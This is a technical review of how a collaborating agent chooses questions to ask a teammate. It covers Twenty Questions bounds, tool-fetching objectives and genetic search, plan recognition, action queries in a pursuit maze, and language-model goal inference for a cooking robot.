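Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (*Twenty (simple) questions*, 2016) note that Huffman's strategy always needs fewer than H + 1 questions on average, where H is the entropy of the belief in bits. They proved that a player can stay within H + 1 with a much shorter list of questions, by numbering the goals and asking only "Is the number below *c*?" or "Is it *c*?" For 50 stations, that list has fewer than 100 questions. Matching the best strategy exactly, whatever the probabilities, takes a list of about 1.25^*n* questions for *n* goals, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For 50 stations, this is about 70,000. Filmus and Mehalel (*Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, 2021) found that some values of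 *n* need fewer and worked out the number for every *n*.

Tool fetching differs from the game in three ways. Several stations may require the same next action, each step the worker takes reveals more about their goal, and a question that names more stations may carry a larger penalty. Researchers have addressed these differences by gradually refining a very simple rule.

### A random half of the stations

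In the simple rule, from Mirsky and colleagues, the fetcher asks whether its teammate's station is in a random half of those still possible. If these are equally likely, the answer gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Repeated halving finds one of *n* stations in at most log₂ *n* questions, rounded up. The maximum is 6 questions for 50 stations and 7 for 100, and the averages are 5.72 and 6.72.

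The rule works well with one toolbox, but Macke and colleagues show that it can fail with two. In their example, the tool for station 1 is in one toolbox and the tools for stations 2 and 3 are in another. The fetcher has reached the toolbox for station 1 and must either pick up the tool or walk on, so it only needs to know whether the goal is station 1.

Half of three stations means one or two of them, and there are three ways to divide the stations like this. Only one of the three separates station 1 from the other two. A random half therefore misses the useful question two times out of three. If the fetcher asks "Is it station 2?" instead, a no leaves stations 1 and 3, and it still doesn't know whether to walk on. With equally likely stations, the fetcher wastes its question in this way 4/9 of the time. (The paper gives "Is your goal station 1?" as its example of a wasted question. This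 must be a slip, because the paper's own method selects that question.)

Identifying the goal takes 1.67 questions on average, whether or not the fetcher asks about station 1 first. But if it asks about station 1 first and the answer is no, it can walk to the other toolbox before asking whether the goal is station 2 or 3. In the meantime, the worker's movements may show which of the two it is.

### Splitting the pairs that need different actions

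Macke and colleagues' first improvement is to count pairs of stations. Let G_B be the set of pairs that call for different next actions, which are the pairs whose zone of branching includes the current step. For each station *i*, let x_i be 1 if the question names that station and 0 if it doesn't. The fetcher chooses the question that gives

max Σ (x_i ⊕ x_j), summed over the pairs (i, j) in G_B.

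The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the term is 1 when the question names exactly one station of the pair. The answer then always rules out one of the two. In the example, G_B contains the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3). "Is it station 1?" splits both pairs, while "Is it station 2?" and "Is it station 3?" each split only one.

When every station calls for a different action, this method gives the same result as halving, because a question that names *k* of *n* stations splits k(n − k) pairs, which is highest when *k* is half of *n*. The methods differ when stations share toolboxes. Suppose 50 stations use five toolboxes, with ten stations to each, and the fetcher must choose a toolbox to walk to. Then 1,000 pairs of stations have different toolboxes. A question that names all the stations of two toolboxes splits 600 of these pairs, and one that names a random half of the stations splits about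 510.

The fetcher finds the best set without evaluating every one. Macke and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers, and solved it with existing software. To keep the program small, they left out any station that doesn't belong to a pair in G_B. If the fetcher was going to ask a question anyway, it added half of these leftover stations to get more information from the answer. This makes sense when every question carries the same charge, but when there is a charge for each station, the added stations increase the total.

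### Weighting the pairs by probability

Counting pairs treats likely and unlikely stations alike. Suppose three stations each need a different next action and have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Any question about one of them splits two pairs, so all three tie. But asking "Is it station 1?" identifies the goal 98% of the time, while asking about either of the others does so only 1% of the time.

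The second objective fixes this by weighting each pair by the probabilities of its two stations:

max Σ (P(g_i) + P(g_j)) (x_i ⊕ x_j).

"Is it station 1?" now scores 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98. Each of the other two questions scores 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01.

This puts the questions in a sensible order, but the score is a poor guide to whether to ask any of them. If the three stations were equally likely, "Is it station 1?" would score only 1.33, although the fetcher would have much more to learn. If the fetcher is already 98% sure of the goal and fetching the wrong tool would waste 10 steps, guessing wastes only 0.2 steps on average. In the 2020 experiments, though, the fetcher asked whenever it was in a zone of querying.

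Golovin and colleagues multiply the two probabilities instead of adding them, so a pair of goals gets a large weight only if both are reasonably likely. The score for "Is it station 1?" is 0.02 in the lopsided case and 0.22 when the stations are equally likely, so it falls as the fetcher becomes more certain.

### Subtracting a charge for each station

Under the first two objectives, asking about station 1 always scores the same as asking about stations 2 and 3, even if each named station adds a charge *sc*. The third objective therefore subtracts the charges:

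max Σ (P(g_i) + P(g_j)) (x_i ⊕ x_j) − Σ x_i · sc.

The table applies all three objectives to the example with two toolboxes. The stations have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the charge is 0.1 per station. The pair (1, 2) has weight 0.9, and the pair (1, 3) has weight 0.6.

| Stations named | Pairs split | Weighted by probability | After the charge | Chance that the answer settles the next action |
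|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 100% |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% |

The third objective is the only one that separates all six questions, and it puts them in the right order.

The objective is weak because it subtracts a cost in steps from a quantity that isn't measured in steps. Suppose the fetcher is at a single toolbox with 50 equally likely stations left, each needing its own tool, and the cost is 0.5 steps per station named. Naming *k* stations scores 2k(50 − k)/50 − 0.5k, which is highest at *k* = 19. With the base cost of 0.5, that question costs 10 steps in total, and the worker might well reveal more than one bit in that time. The objective also leaves out the base cost, which doesn't affect which question ranks highest but does affect whether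 the fetcher should ask at all.

### Searching for a question that is worth its price

The planner that Macke and colleagues published in 2021 measures both sides in steps. It estimates a question's value from the expected zones of querying, as the number of steps of waiting that the answer is likely to save. The fetcher then follows three rules at each time step:

1. If the current step is not in the zone of querying for any pair of remaining stations, act without asking.
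2. Otherwise, search for the question with the highest value minus price.
3. Ask that question only if its value is greater than its price.

The third rule stops the fetcher from asking when a zone of querying exists only because of a route the worker is very unlikely to take.

The integer program no longer works for the new value, because the zones for different pairs can overlap and the saving from an answer isn't a sum over separate pairs. Macke and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It represents each question as a row of 50 zeros and ones, one for each station, and keeps a population of 50 rows. To make a new generation, it picks small groups of rows and uses the best row in each group as a parent. It then combines pieces of two parents into new rows and flips each of their digits with probability 0.001. After 100 generations,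 the fetcher takes the best question found.

The algorithm thus scores about 5,000 questions out of hundreds of trillions, so it may miss the best one. Only about one new row in 20 contains a flipped digit, so nearly all the variety comes from recombining the initial rows.

### Asking again, and when to stop

The fetcher can use any of these methods repeatedly, updating its belief after every answer. When Mirsky and colleagues tested repeated questions, their fetcher stopped asking once it knew the goal. With several toolboxes, a fetcher can often stop earlier, because it only needs to know its next action. In the example with two toolboxes, a no to "Is it station 1?" is enough to send it to the other toolbox.

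Postponing the remaining questions adds very little to the total number of questions. With 50 equally likely stations, ten to each of five toolboxes, finding the right toolbox takes 2.4 questions on average, and finding the station among its ten takes another 3.4. The total is 5.8, compared with 5.72 for finding the station directly. The fetcher can postpone the last 3.4 questions until it reaches the toolbox, and by then the worker's steps may have made most of them unnecessary.

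A fetcher that names random halves can rarely stop early in this way. When it has narrowed the list to two stations, they belong to different toolboxes 82% of the time, so it usually has to identify the station before it knows which toolbox to visit.

Golovin and colleagues turned this stopping rule into an algorithm with a performance guarantee. It draws a line between every two goals that need different actions and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. An answer removes a line if it rules out either goal. The learner always asks the question expected to remove the most weight per unit of effort, and stops when no lines are left, because the remaining goals then all need the same action. If the answers contain no errors, the expected total effort is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely goal. For 50 equally likely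 stations this is 8.8 times, which is a loose limit. Methods that choose each question by its immediate value, or by how much it tells the learner about the right action, have no limit that grows only logarithmically with the number of goals.

The guarantee applies when each goal has one right action, the learner keeps asking until it is certain of that action, and questions are its only source of information. A fetcher can also watch its teammate or guess, so it may do better if it stops asking before it is certain.

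Comparing stations in pairs can also fail if some stations accept more than one tool. Suppose station a can use tool 1 or 2, station b can use 2 or 3, and station c can use 1 or 3. Any two stations share a tool, so no pair needs splitting and every question scores zero. But no tool works at all three, so the fetcher can't safely choose one. Asking "Is it station c?" would solve the problem, because tool 2 works if the answer is no and tool 1 works if it is yes. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) handles such cases by joining larger groups of hypotheses as well as pairs. It weights each group by the product of its hypotheses' probabilities, then chooses tests that remove as much of this weight as possible.

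### Experiments with the three objectives

Macke and colleagues tested the three objectives on 50 × 50 grids with 100 stations and five toolboxes placed at random, and averaged the results over 100 layouts. For comparison, they also tested a fetcher whose questions named random halves of the stations, and one that never asked but waited whenever it was unsure what to do. Every question carried a base penalty of 0.5, plus a penalty per station that ranged from 0 to 0.5.

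All the fetchers that asked questions did worse as the charge rose. This is to be expected, since naming half of 100 stations takes 5.5 steps at a charge of 0.1 and 25.5 steps at 0.5. The fetcher that subtracted the charge got worse much more slowly than the others and was never significantly worse than the one that never asked.

The researchers repeated the test with workers that tended to choose either nearby or distant stations. They set the probabilities with a softmax function, which made each station's probability proportional to e raised to the distance for workers that preferred distant stations, and to e raised to minus the distance for the others. If they used distances in steps without rescaling them, a station one step further in the preferred direction was 2.7 times as likely. These are strong preferences, so the fetcher had a good idea of the goal before it saw the worker move.

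The worker's preferences mainly affected the fetcher that never asked. It did better when the worker preferred nearby stations, because the worker soon revealed where it was going, and worse when the worker preferred distant ones. The other fetchers ranked much the same in both cases. An experiment that tests only one kind of worker can therefore make asking look more or less useful than it would be with other kinds.

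### Experiments with the genetic search

The 2021 tests used smaller grids, 20 × 20, with 50 stations and five toolboxes. Macke and colleagues again averaged over 100 random layouts and kept the same range of prices. The new planner faced four other fetchers:

- one that never asked;
- one that asked random questions once it was in a zone of querying;
- one that used the third objective, with probabilities and charges;
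- one that grouped the stations by the action they called for, then asked about the group of median size.

The last of these is a simple way to find the right toolbox first and the right station later.

When the worker preferred distant stations, the new planner did about as well as the simpler rules if there was no penalty for asking, but its advantage became large as the penalty rose. It asked 23% fewer questions at a penalty of 0.5 than at zero, because it stops asking when no question is worth the penalty. A fetcher that follows the simpler rules keeps asking as long as it is in a zone.

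The planner did less well when it had less to gain from the probabilities or the charge:

| Worker's choice of station | No charge per station | Higher charges |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers distant stations | About equal to the simpler rules | New planner clearly best |
| All equally likely | About equal to the simpler rules | Not significantly better than the third objective until the charge exceeded 0.4 |
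| Prefers nearby stations | Slightly worse than the third objective and the grouping rule | Not significantly better than the third objective until the charge exceeded 0.2 |

When the stations were nearby and the penalty for asking was higher, only the new planner consistently did better than never asking. The improvement was small because the worker revealed its goal quickly.

Macke and colleagues suggest that the genetic search partly explains the weaker results. If all stations are equally likely and naming them carries no penalty, adding a fourth station to a question about three barely changes the question's value, so the search has little basis for choosing which questions to keep. This is plausible, but the method of valuing questions could also be at fault, since it relies on averages and pairwise comparisons. A test with 12 stations could settle this. Only 2,047 different questions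 would be possible, so the researchers could check them all and see whether the genetic search had missed a better one.

The planner also asked more of its questions early in the episode than the third objective or the grouping rule did. According to Macke and colleagues, it identified the goal sooner but took longer to know a best next action. This is the reverse of finding the toolbox first. Asking early gives up some of the benefit of watching, which may be another reason the grouping rule did slightly better when the worker went to nearby stations and there was no penalty for asking.

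### Computing time

The new planner needs far more computing time than the simpler rules. Calculating the expected divergence points took several hours per layout on average, although the fetcher can do this before the episode begins because the calculation doesn't depend on what the worker does. After that, each simulated episode took 8.9 seconds, including 6.1 seconds for the genetic search, compared with less than 0.23 seconds for the simpler rules.

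The 8.9 seconds are unlikely to matter with a human teammate, because they cover a whole episode. When people played the worker in the experiment by Mannem and colleagues, a single step took five seconds. The hours of preparation are a greater obstacle. A hospital robot would have to repeat the preparation whenever a corridor closed or it met physicians who walked differently. The preparation time also grows quickly, since a 50 × 50 grid with 100 stations requires calculating about 25 times as many values for the worker as the smaller grids did.

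After the preparation, the time needed to choose questions grows roughly with the square of the number of stations. Doubling the stations from 50 to 100 would multiply this time by about 4.7 if the population and the number of generations stay the same. But a population of 50 may be too small for a list twice as long.

The third objective is the sensible starting point for a designer. It needs no lengthy preparation, and it performed about as well as the newer planner when stations were equally likely and the penalty for asking was moderate. The newer planner is worth the preparation when the penalty is large and the layout stays the same for many episodes.

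### Asking about whole plans

Sometimes the learner wants to know both the teammate's goal and how the teammate will reach it. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) studied this with students using VirtualLabs, a simulated chemistry laboratory. In one exercise, students must find out which of four substances react. Some students mix the substances in pairs, and others put all four in one flask. A student who has mixed only two substances so far could be following either plan.

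Each hypothesis about the student is a set of plans, because the student may be pursuing several goals at once and may also be making mistakes. The average number of hypotheses rose from 19 after three actions to 363 after five and 11,759 after seven.

Asking the student to describe everything would take a long time and invite errors. Asking whether one complete hypothesis is correct isn't much better, because a no rules out only that hypothesis. The program instead asks whether the student is following one particular plan, which may appear in many hypotheses. The researchers compared three rules for choosing the plan:

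- *Most probable hypothesis*: take a plan from the likeliest hypothesis that the program has not yet asked about.
- *Most probable plan*: add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain each plan, and ask about the plan with the highest total.
- *Minimal entropy*: work out which hypotheses would remain after a yes and after a no, and ask about the plan with the lowest expected entropy afterwards.

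The most probable plan can be a poor one to ask about. If it appears in hypotheses with a total probability of 0.95, the answer will almost certainly be yes and will rule out very little. The minimal entropy rule avoids such questions by considering both possible answers. This is the same as choosing by information gain, and it suits a program that only has to understand what the student is doing.

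When the program updates its hypotheses after an answer, it has to allow for incomplete plans, because two different ones can develop into the same complete plan. Suppose it asks whether the student will mix pairs, with A and C next, and another hypothesis says that the student will mix pairs and finish with C and D. One student could carry out both plans. After a yes, the program keeps every hypothesis containing a plan that could still develop into the same complete plan as the one it asked about. After a no, it removes every hypothesis containing the plan it asked about or a more detailed version of it. The researchers proved that these rules never remove a hypothesis that could still develop into the correct one.

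They tested the rules on 35 records of students at work and on 100 simulated cases. The table gives the average number of questions asked, after seven observed actions, until no further question could rule anything out.

| | Chemistry students | Simulated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses at the start | 11,759 | 25 |
| Questions: minimal entropy | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Questions: most probable plan | 18.9 | 21.0 |
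| Questions: most probable hypothesis | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| Questions: random plan | 27.8 | 28.7 |

Minimal entropy did best in both tasks, though its lead over the most probable plan was not significant for the students at this stage. Its advantage over the other rules was generally significant during the first five questions, which matters more in practice because few students would put up with 18 questions.

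The two tasks needed almost the same number of questions, although one began with 470 times as many hypotheses. Perfect halving would take about 14 questions for 11,759 hypotheses, so 18.3 is close to the best possible, but it would take only five for 25 hypotheses. The simulated cases, which started with 25, also ended with about 30% of them left, so each question removed roughly one. The researchers attributed the remaining hypotheses to ambiguity that no further question could resolve. Progress was probably slow because the program could ask only about single plans, and few of those plans divided the hypotheses evenly.

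The method treats all questions as equally burdensome and tries only to ask as few as possible. It doesn't consider whether watching the student's next action would be better than asking. A longer journal version, *Sequential plan recognition* (2018), also analyzes the computation and how the features of a task affect the results. The 2017 paper looks only one question ahead, but work had already begun on a version that would plan several questions in advance.

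## Asking about the next move instead of the goal

Asking about a goal or plan is only useful if the teammate has one that it can name. An unfamiliar robot may follow simple rules and be unable to say what the rules are for. Other teammates have a goal but keep changing it, and *Tuning Belief Revision for Coordination with Inconsistent Teammates* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015) is about how to follow them.

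Sometimes the learner already knows its teammate's goal and still can't coordinate. *The Role of Models and Communication in the Ad Hoc Multiagent Team* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015) describes two rescue robots, Tom and Mary, that have to get out of a room with two doors. One door is shut and a desk blocks the other. Tom can only open doors, while Mary can also move the desk. If both try the same thing, they collide and fail. Tom knows that Mary wants to leave the room, but not which door she will try.

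Sarratt and Jhala proposed asking about actions instead of goals: "What would you currently do if found in the state ... ?" They argue that a teammate may not be able to reason about goals or joint plans, but every agent has to choose an action in each state. The smallest useful answer is therefore one action for one state, either the present state, as in Tom's case, or one that the team may reach later. Asking ahead matters most when the teammate's action is irreversible, because the learner may see it too late to adapt.

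### What a query about one state is worth

In their 2016 paper, Sarratt and Jhala apply the value of information to these queries. The learner has a model of the teammate, which gives the probability Pr(a | s) that the teammate takes action a in state s. It also has a plan π, made a fixed number of steps ahead from the present state s₀. The value of asking about state s is

U(s) = Σ Pr(a | s) [V′(s₀, π′) − V′(s₀, π)].

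The sum runs over the actions the teammate might name. V′ is the expected value once the learner knows the teammate will take action a in state s, and π′ is the best plan given that answer.

Suppose two agents are chasing prey through a maze, and both must enter the prey's square to catch it. The teammate has reached a fork and will go north with probability 0.6 or west with probability 0.4. The learner is at its own fork and must choose a side at the same moment. An immediate catch is worth 10, but if the agents choose different sides, the prey escapes and the later catch is worth only 4.

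Without asking, the learner should go north, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If it asks and the teammate answers "north", the learner keeps its plan and gains nothing. If the teammate answers "west", the learner switches and gains 6. The query is therefore worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

Suppose the team is a few steps away and has a 50% chance of reaching these forks. If the learner's earlier moves stay the same, the query is worth half as much, 1.2. The formula therefore gives a higher value to questions about states the team is likely to reach soon.

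Sarratt and Jhala's learner asks whenever the value of asking exceeds the penalty for it, which can make it ask too early. With a penalty of 1, asking now has a net value of 0.2. If the learner waits until the team reaches the forks, it asks only half the time and gains a net 1.4 each time it does, an average of 0.7.

### Updating only the path back to the present

The learner may have thousands of states to ask about. Planning once by dynamic programming takes on the order of h|A||S|² calculations, where h is the number of steps the learner looks ahead, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. Replanning for each of the |A| possible answers about each of the |S| states raises this to h|A|²|S|³.

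Most of that work would recalculate values that haven't changed. An answer about one state affects only the value of that state and of the states that lead to it, so Sarratt and Jhala use a shorter procedure:

1. For each possible answer, calculate the new value of the queried state.
2. Go back to the state before it in the plan. Recalculate that state's value, using the new value for the queried state and the stored values for all the others.
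3. Repeat this until reaching the present state.
4. Average the results over the possible answers and subtract the value of the original plan.

The path back has at most h steps, and each step involves comparing up to |A| actions. Doing this for each of the |A| answers about each of the |S| states takes on the order of h|S||A|² calculations. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the total falls from 160 billion to 160,000.

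Even this would be too slow for every state of a real maze. The maze in the experiment below allows about 51.5 billion arrangements of agents and prey. The learner therefore considers only the states it encounters when it plans by sampling possible futures. It also evaluates each query separately, so it misses queries that are useless alone but useful together. The dissertation *Communicating Plans in Ad Hoc Multiagent Teams* shows that finding the best set of queries is intractable and uses approximate methods instead.

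### The maze experiment

Sarratt and Jhala tested these queries in a maze with four fleeing prey, where the learner and one teammate had to catch any one of them together. The teammate chose a target at random, pursued it on 90% of turns and moved randomly on the rest. At each step it could also switch targets, with probability

0.2 × (distance to the current target) / (sum of the distances to all targets).

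If all four prey are equally far away, this is 5% per step. If the current target is nine squares away and the other three are each three squares away, it is 10%.

The researchers built two learners. The *No Priors* learner started with no model of the teammate and gave every action the same probability. It then counted what the teammate did in each state, adding one to every count so that no action had zero probability. If the teammate had gone north three times and west once from a square with four possible actions, the learner would give north a probability of 4/8 and west 2/8.

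The *With Priors* learner started with a set of known models and a belief about which one fitted the teammate. When a model made a wrong prediction, the learner multiplied that model's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, before rescaling, so one random move couldn't eliminate the right model. If two models were equally likely and only one predicted the teammate's move, that model's probability rose to 0.73.

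The With Priors learner should need fewer questions because a known model makes predictions for every state, while a count for one state gives no information about the next. Sarratt and Jhala give no separate results for this learner, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

The No Priors learner played 100 consecutive trials, keeping its counts from one trial to the next and asking every query with a positive value. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the number of queries per trial tended to fall. The decline was statistically significant but weak, with a Spearman correlation of −0.336, where −1 would mean a fall in every trial and 0 no trend.

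A follow-up with three prey, *Communicating Intentions for Coordination with Unknown Teammates* (Santarra and Jhala, 2016; Santarra previously published as Sarratt), helps explain why. It compared three kinds of teammate.

| Teammate | Correlation between trial number and queries |
|---|---|
| Always chases the same target in the same way | −0.627 |
| Picks a random target at the start of each trial | −0.295 |
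| Switches targets and sometimes moves randomly | −0.130 (not significant) |

The more a teammate varied, the more often the team reached states that the learner had not seen before, where its counts didn't help. The last teammate most resembles the one in the maze with four prey, so asking probably doesn't decline much with teammates of this kind.

Sarratt and Jhala also set a fixed penalty for each query and ran 100 trials at each penalty level. Higher penalties ruled out the less valuable queries, so the learner asked rarely and planned with more uncertainty. With lower penalties, it asked more and its expected utility rose further. But that utility was the learner's own estimate, which more information should raise whenever the model is right. Sarratt and Jhala didn't measure whether asking helped the team catch prey sooner.

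The learner asked most often near the starting position, partly because every trial began there. Away from the start, Sarratt (2016), in *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates*, reports that queries were more frequent at branching points than at neighbouring squares. The changes of plan that followed the answers also peaked at branching points. In a corridor, the teammate rarely turned back, so the learner could soon predict its next step, but at a fork the learner could remain unsure even after many observations.

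All these values depend on the learner's predictions, and language models may predict poorly. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents on household tasks in which they didn't tell each other their plans. Making each agent predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Letting each agent see what its partner was doing reduced wasted effort with all four models. A designer who uses such a model to choose queries should first check its predictions against what teammates do.

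### What each question demands of the teammate

A teammate can answer a question about its goal only if it has a goal and shares a way of naming it with the learner. Answering a question about an action takes less abstract thinking, but the teammate must still understand the learner's description of the state and consider a state it isn't in. An ordinary program can do this by running its decision rule on the described state.

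People may find it easier to answer a question about their goal than one about their next move. A physician can readily say "room A", but might struggle with "What would you do if you were at the second junction and I was at the toolbox?" Cohn, Durfee and Singh suggest showing a human operator the state as an annotated picture or a short simulated video (*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, 2011).

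A language model can answer either question fluently, but its answer may be wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when someone objected. Their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave a similar correlation, 0.28.

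Other evidence is more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. Researchers disagree about whether this shows privileged access or only that a model resembles itself more than any other model. None of this work tested next moves in a team, but it gives a reason to describe the exact state and have the model choose an action there, rather than ask about its general habits.

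### How much one answer settles

The learner can predict the teammate's direction at many forks in the maze if the teammate names its prey, but at only one if it says "north". The goal doesn't always determine the next action, though. Tom knew Mary's goal and still needed to ask, and a physician heading for room A in the earlier example has five shortest routes to choose from.

A learner gets more from an answer about one action if it also treats the answer as evidence about the goal. Cohn and colleagues studied an agent that didn't know what its operator valued and could ask which action the operator would take in a given state. The agent applied Bayes' rule to 2,500 possible sets of rewards, so one answer could change its predictions across a grid of 441 squares. In Sarratt and Jhala's formula, an answer changes the prediction only for the state the learner asked about.

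Cohn and colleagues also compared two rules for choosing a query. One picks the query with the highest expected gain in value, and the other asks about the state where the operator's action is most uncertain. The value rule chose the better first question in every grid test and usually did better over five questions. But in a driving task, the uncertainty rule evaluated a query about 200 times faster. When computing time was short, the best method used uncertainty to rank 16 candidate queries, then calculated the expected gain for the leading ones.

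The learner can also ask about several states at once, for example what Mary does in any room with a closed door. Mary might answer "I open it", which would cover many situations, but if her choice depends on other details, she would have to give a longer, conditional answer. Sarratt and Jhala suggest penalizing queries according to the length of the reply, since otherwise the learner could ask for the teammate's entire policy.

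### How fast an answer goes stale

An answer about the goal stays useful only while the teammate keeps that goal. If the teammate in the maze has a 5% chance of switching prey at each step, the chance that it hasn't switched is 60% after 10 steps and 36% after 20.

Asking about an action doesn't avoid this problem if the state is far ahead. The teammate's action at a distant fork depends on its target, which may change before it gets there. This is why Sarratt and Jhala included "currently" in their question. An answer about the present state has little time to become outdated because the learner uses it immediately. It may still be wrong, since a teammate that sometimes moves at random may not do what it said.

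If a teammate always takes the same action in the same state, the learner can reuse an answer about its next action in later episodes, whereas an answer about its goal, such as "station 2", is no help once the teammate has a new destination.

A question about the teammate's current subgoal falls between asking about the next move and asking about the goal. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) tested a robot that poured juice while a person made sandwiches in the same kitchen. Both knew the goal was to prepare four meals, but the person kept moving between the pantry, the cooking stations and the wrapping stations. The robot could ask "Where are you going?", and the answer covered several steps but was useful only until the person got there. Its planner assumed that people would answer 90% of the time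 and that 90% of the answers it heard would be correct.

In an experiment with 15 participants, the team took 88.4 seconds on average when the robot planned its messages this way, 95.4 when it stayed silent, and 98.7 when it followed hand-written rules for when to speak. The robot could also announce its own plans and give instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking.

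## Asking people in ordinary language

The juice-pouring robot could ask where a person was going because the kitchen offered only a few places to go. Someone who tells a robot "I want a quick Italian dinner" might mean any of many dishes, including some that its designers never considered. The robot then has no list of goals to assign probabilities to or questions to choose from, and researchers now use language models to supply both lists.

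### Replacing the lists with a language model

The learner still weighs what an answer would improve against the price of asking, but a language model fills in the parts:

1. *Propose goals.* The model reads the request and everything that has happened since, and writes a handful of goals that would explain them.
2. *Weigh them.* It scores how well each goal fits the evidence, and the learner rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
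3. *Invent questions.* It writes several questions that might tell these goals apart.
4. *Predict answers.* It plays the part of a person with each goal in turn and answers each question as that person would.
5. *Judge the results.* The learner updates its weights for each predicted answer, picks an action, and has the model score how well that action would serve each goal.

Suppose the person who wants the Italian dinner starts boiling water. The model might propose pasta with red sauce, pasta with white sauce and risotto, and score their fit at 8, 8 and 4 out of 10. Dividing each score by the total of 20 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same belief as for the three stations at the toolbox. If the robot's next job is to fetch either pasta or rice, it should ask "Pasta or rice?" now and leave "Red or white sauce?" until the pasta is cooking.

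Errors can enter at every step. The rescaling treats a score of 8 as twice as likely as a 4, which may be wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use such scores because the obvious alternative, the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, often changes with irrelevant features such as typos and length. A more serious problem is that the person may want a dish the model hasn't proposed. This can't be detected from the weights, because they add up to 1 whether or not the right goal has been proposed. The systems below therefore let the model drop goals and add new ones during the conversation.

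The pipeline also takes a lot of computation. With five goals and five candidate questions, the model has to predict 25 answers before the learner can decide whether to ask anything.

### A cooking robot that watches and listens

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), a system for a robot that prepares a meal with a person. The two take turns. The person states a loose preference, such as "something healthy", and starts cooking. The robot guesses the dish from both the words and the actions. A language model scores how strongly each likely dish and each stated preference favours each possible next action. The robot looks a few turns ahead, finds the sequence of actions with the highest total score, carries out the first action and then plans again.

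Before planning, the robot decides whether to ask a question. The price of asking is highest just after the last question and then falls in a straight line:

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × Δt / T,

where Δt is the time since the last question. Once Δt reaches T, the price stays at C_min. The robot asks when

H > C(t) × log n,

where H is the entropy of its belief and n is the number of goals it considers plausible. Since log n is the highest entropy that n goals can have, the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds C(t).

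For example, suppose the threshold for asking falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over the six time steps after a question. If the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, its entropy is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.68 of the maximum. It doesn't ask two steps after its last question, when the threshold is 0.7, but it asks one step later, when the threshold drops to 0.6.

Ghose and colleagues included log n because they expected uncertainty to be more worth resolving when there are more goals. But multiplying the penalty for asking by log n cancels the influence of the number of goals. Uncertainty counts as 100% whether there are two equally likely dishes or sixteen.

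The robot decides whether to ask by comparing its total uncertainty with the penalty for asking, although the paper describes it as asking only when the expected information gain outweighs that penalty. Total uncertainty is only an upper limit on what a question can resolve. Suppose the robot can't tell which of four salads the person is making, the salads differ only in their dressing, and its candidate questions are about temperature and appliances. No answer would rule out any of the salads, but the robot asks anyway because its uncertainty is at the maximum. The robot already estimates the information gain of each question when it chooses which one to ask, so it could do this first and compare the best estimate with the penalty.

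To keep that estimate simple, Ghose and colleagues assume that all answers to a question are equally likely, which can make the robot prefer a less informative question. With eight equally likely dishes, "Is it the fruit salad?" gets a yes only one time in eight and gains 0.54 bits on average. If the robot assumes a yes half the time, it calculates a gain of 1.60 bits, although a yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit on average. It would therefore rank this question above one that splits the dishes into two groups of four, which does gain 1 bit. The assumption is unnecessary because the robot can calculate the probability of each answer from its current belief.

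### How much the questions helped in the kitchen

The simulated tests covered 967 meals. For each meal, a simulated person had one of 30 recipes in mind and stated two preferences that fitted it, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The recipes averaged about 23 steps. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the robot caused every extra step. In the main test, the robot didn't know the list of recipes.

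| Method | Extra steps per meal | Share of time steps with the right dish ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model choosing actions directly | 13.1 | 56% |
| Dialogue only | 13.4 | 57% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 | 79% |

Most of the saving came from combining words, actions and planning, without any questions. The questions made the robot much better at naming the dish but only slightly better at helping. With the small model, the robot asked about 1.9 questions per meal, which saved 0.8 steps. If each question took up a step, as in the tool fetching domain, asking would have used more steps than it saved.

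Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through the meal. This conflicts with the accuracy figures of 75–79%, because a robot that made no wrong guess after that point would have been right at least 93% of the time. The accuracy figures are the more cautious ones to use.

Knowing the possible goals helped more than asking. When the robot had the list of 30 recipes, it wasted 1.9 steps without questions and 1.6 with them. When it also had many examples of how to prepare each recipe, those numbers fell to 0.12 and zero.

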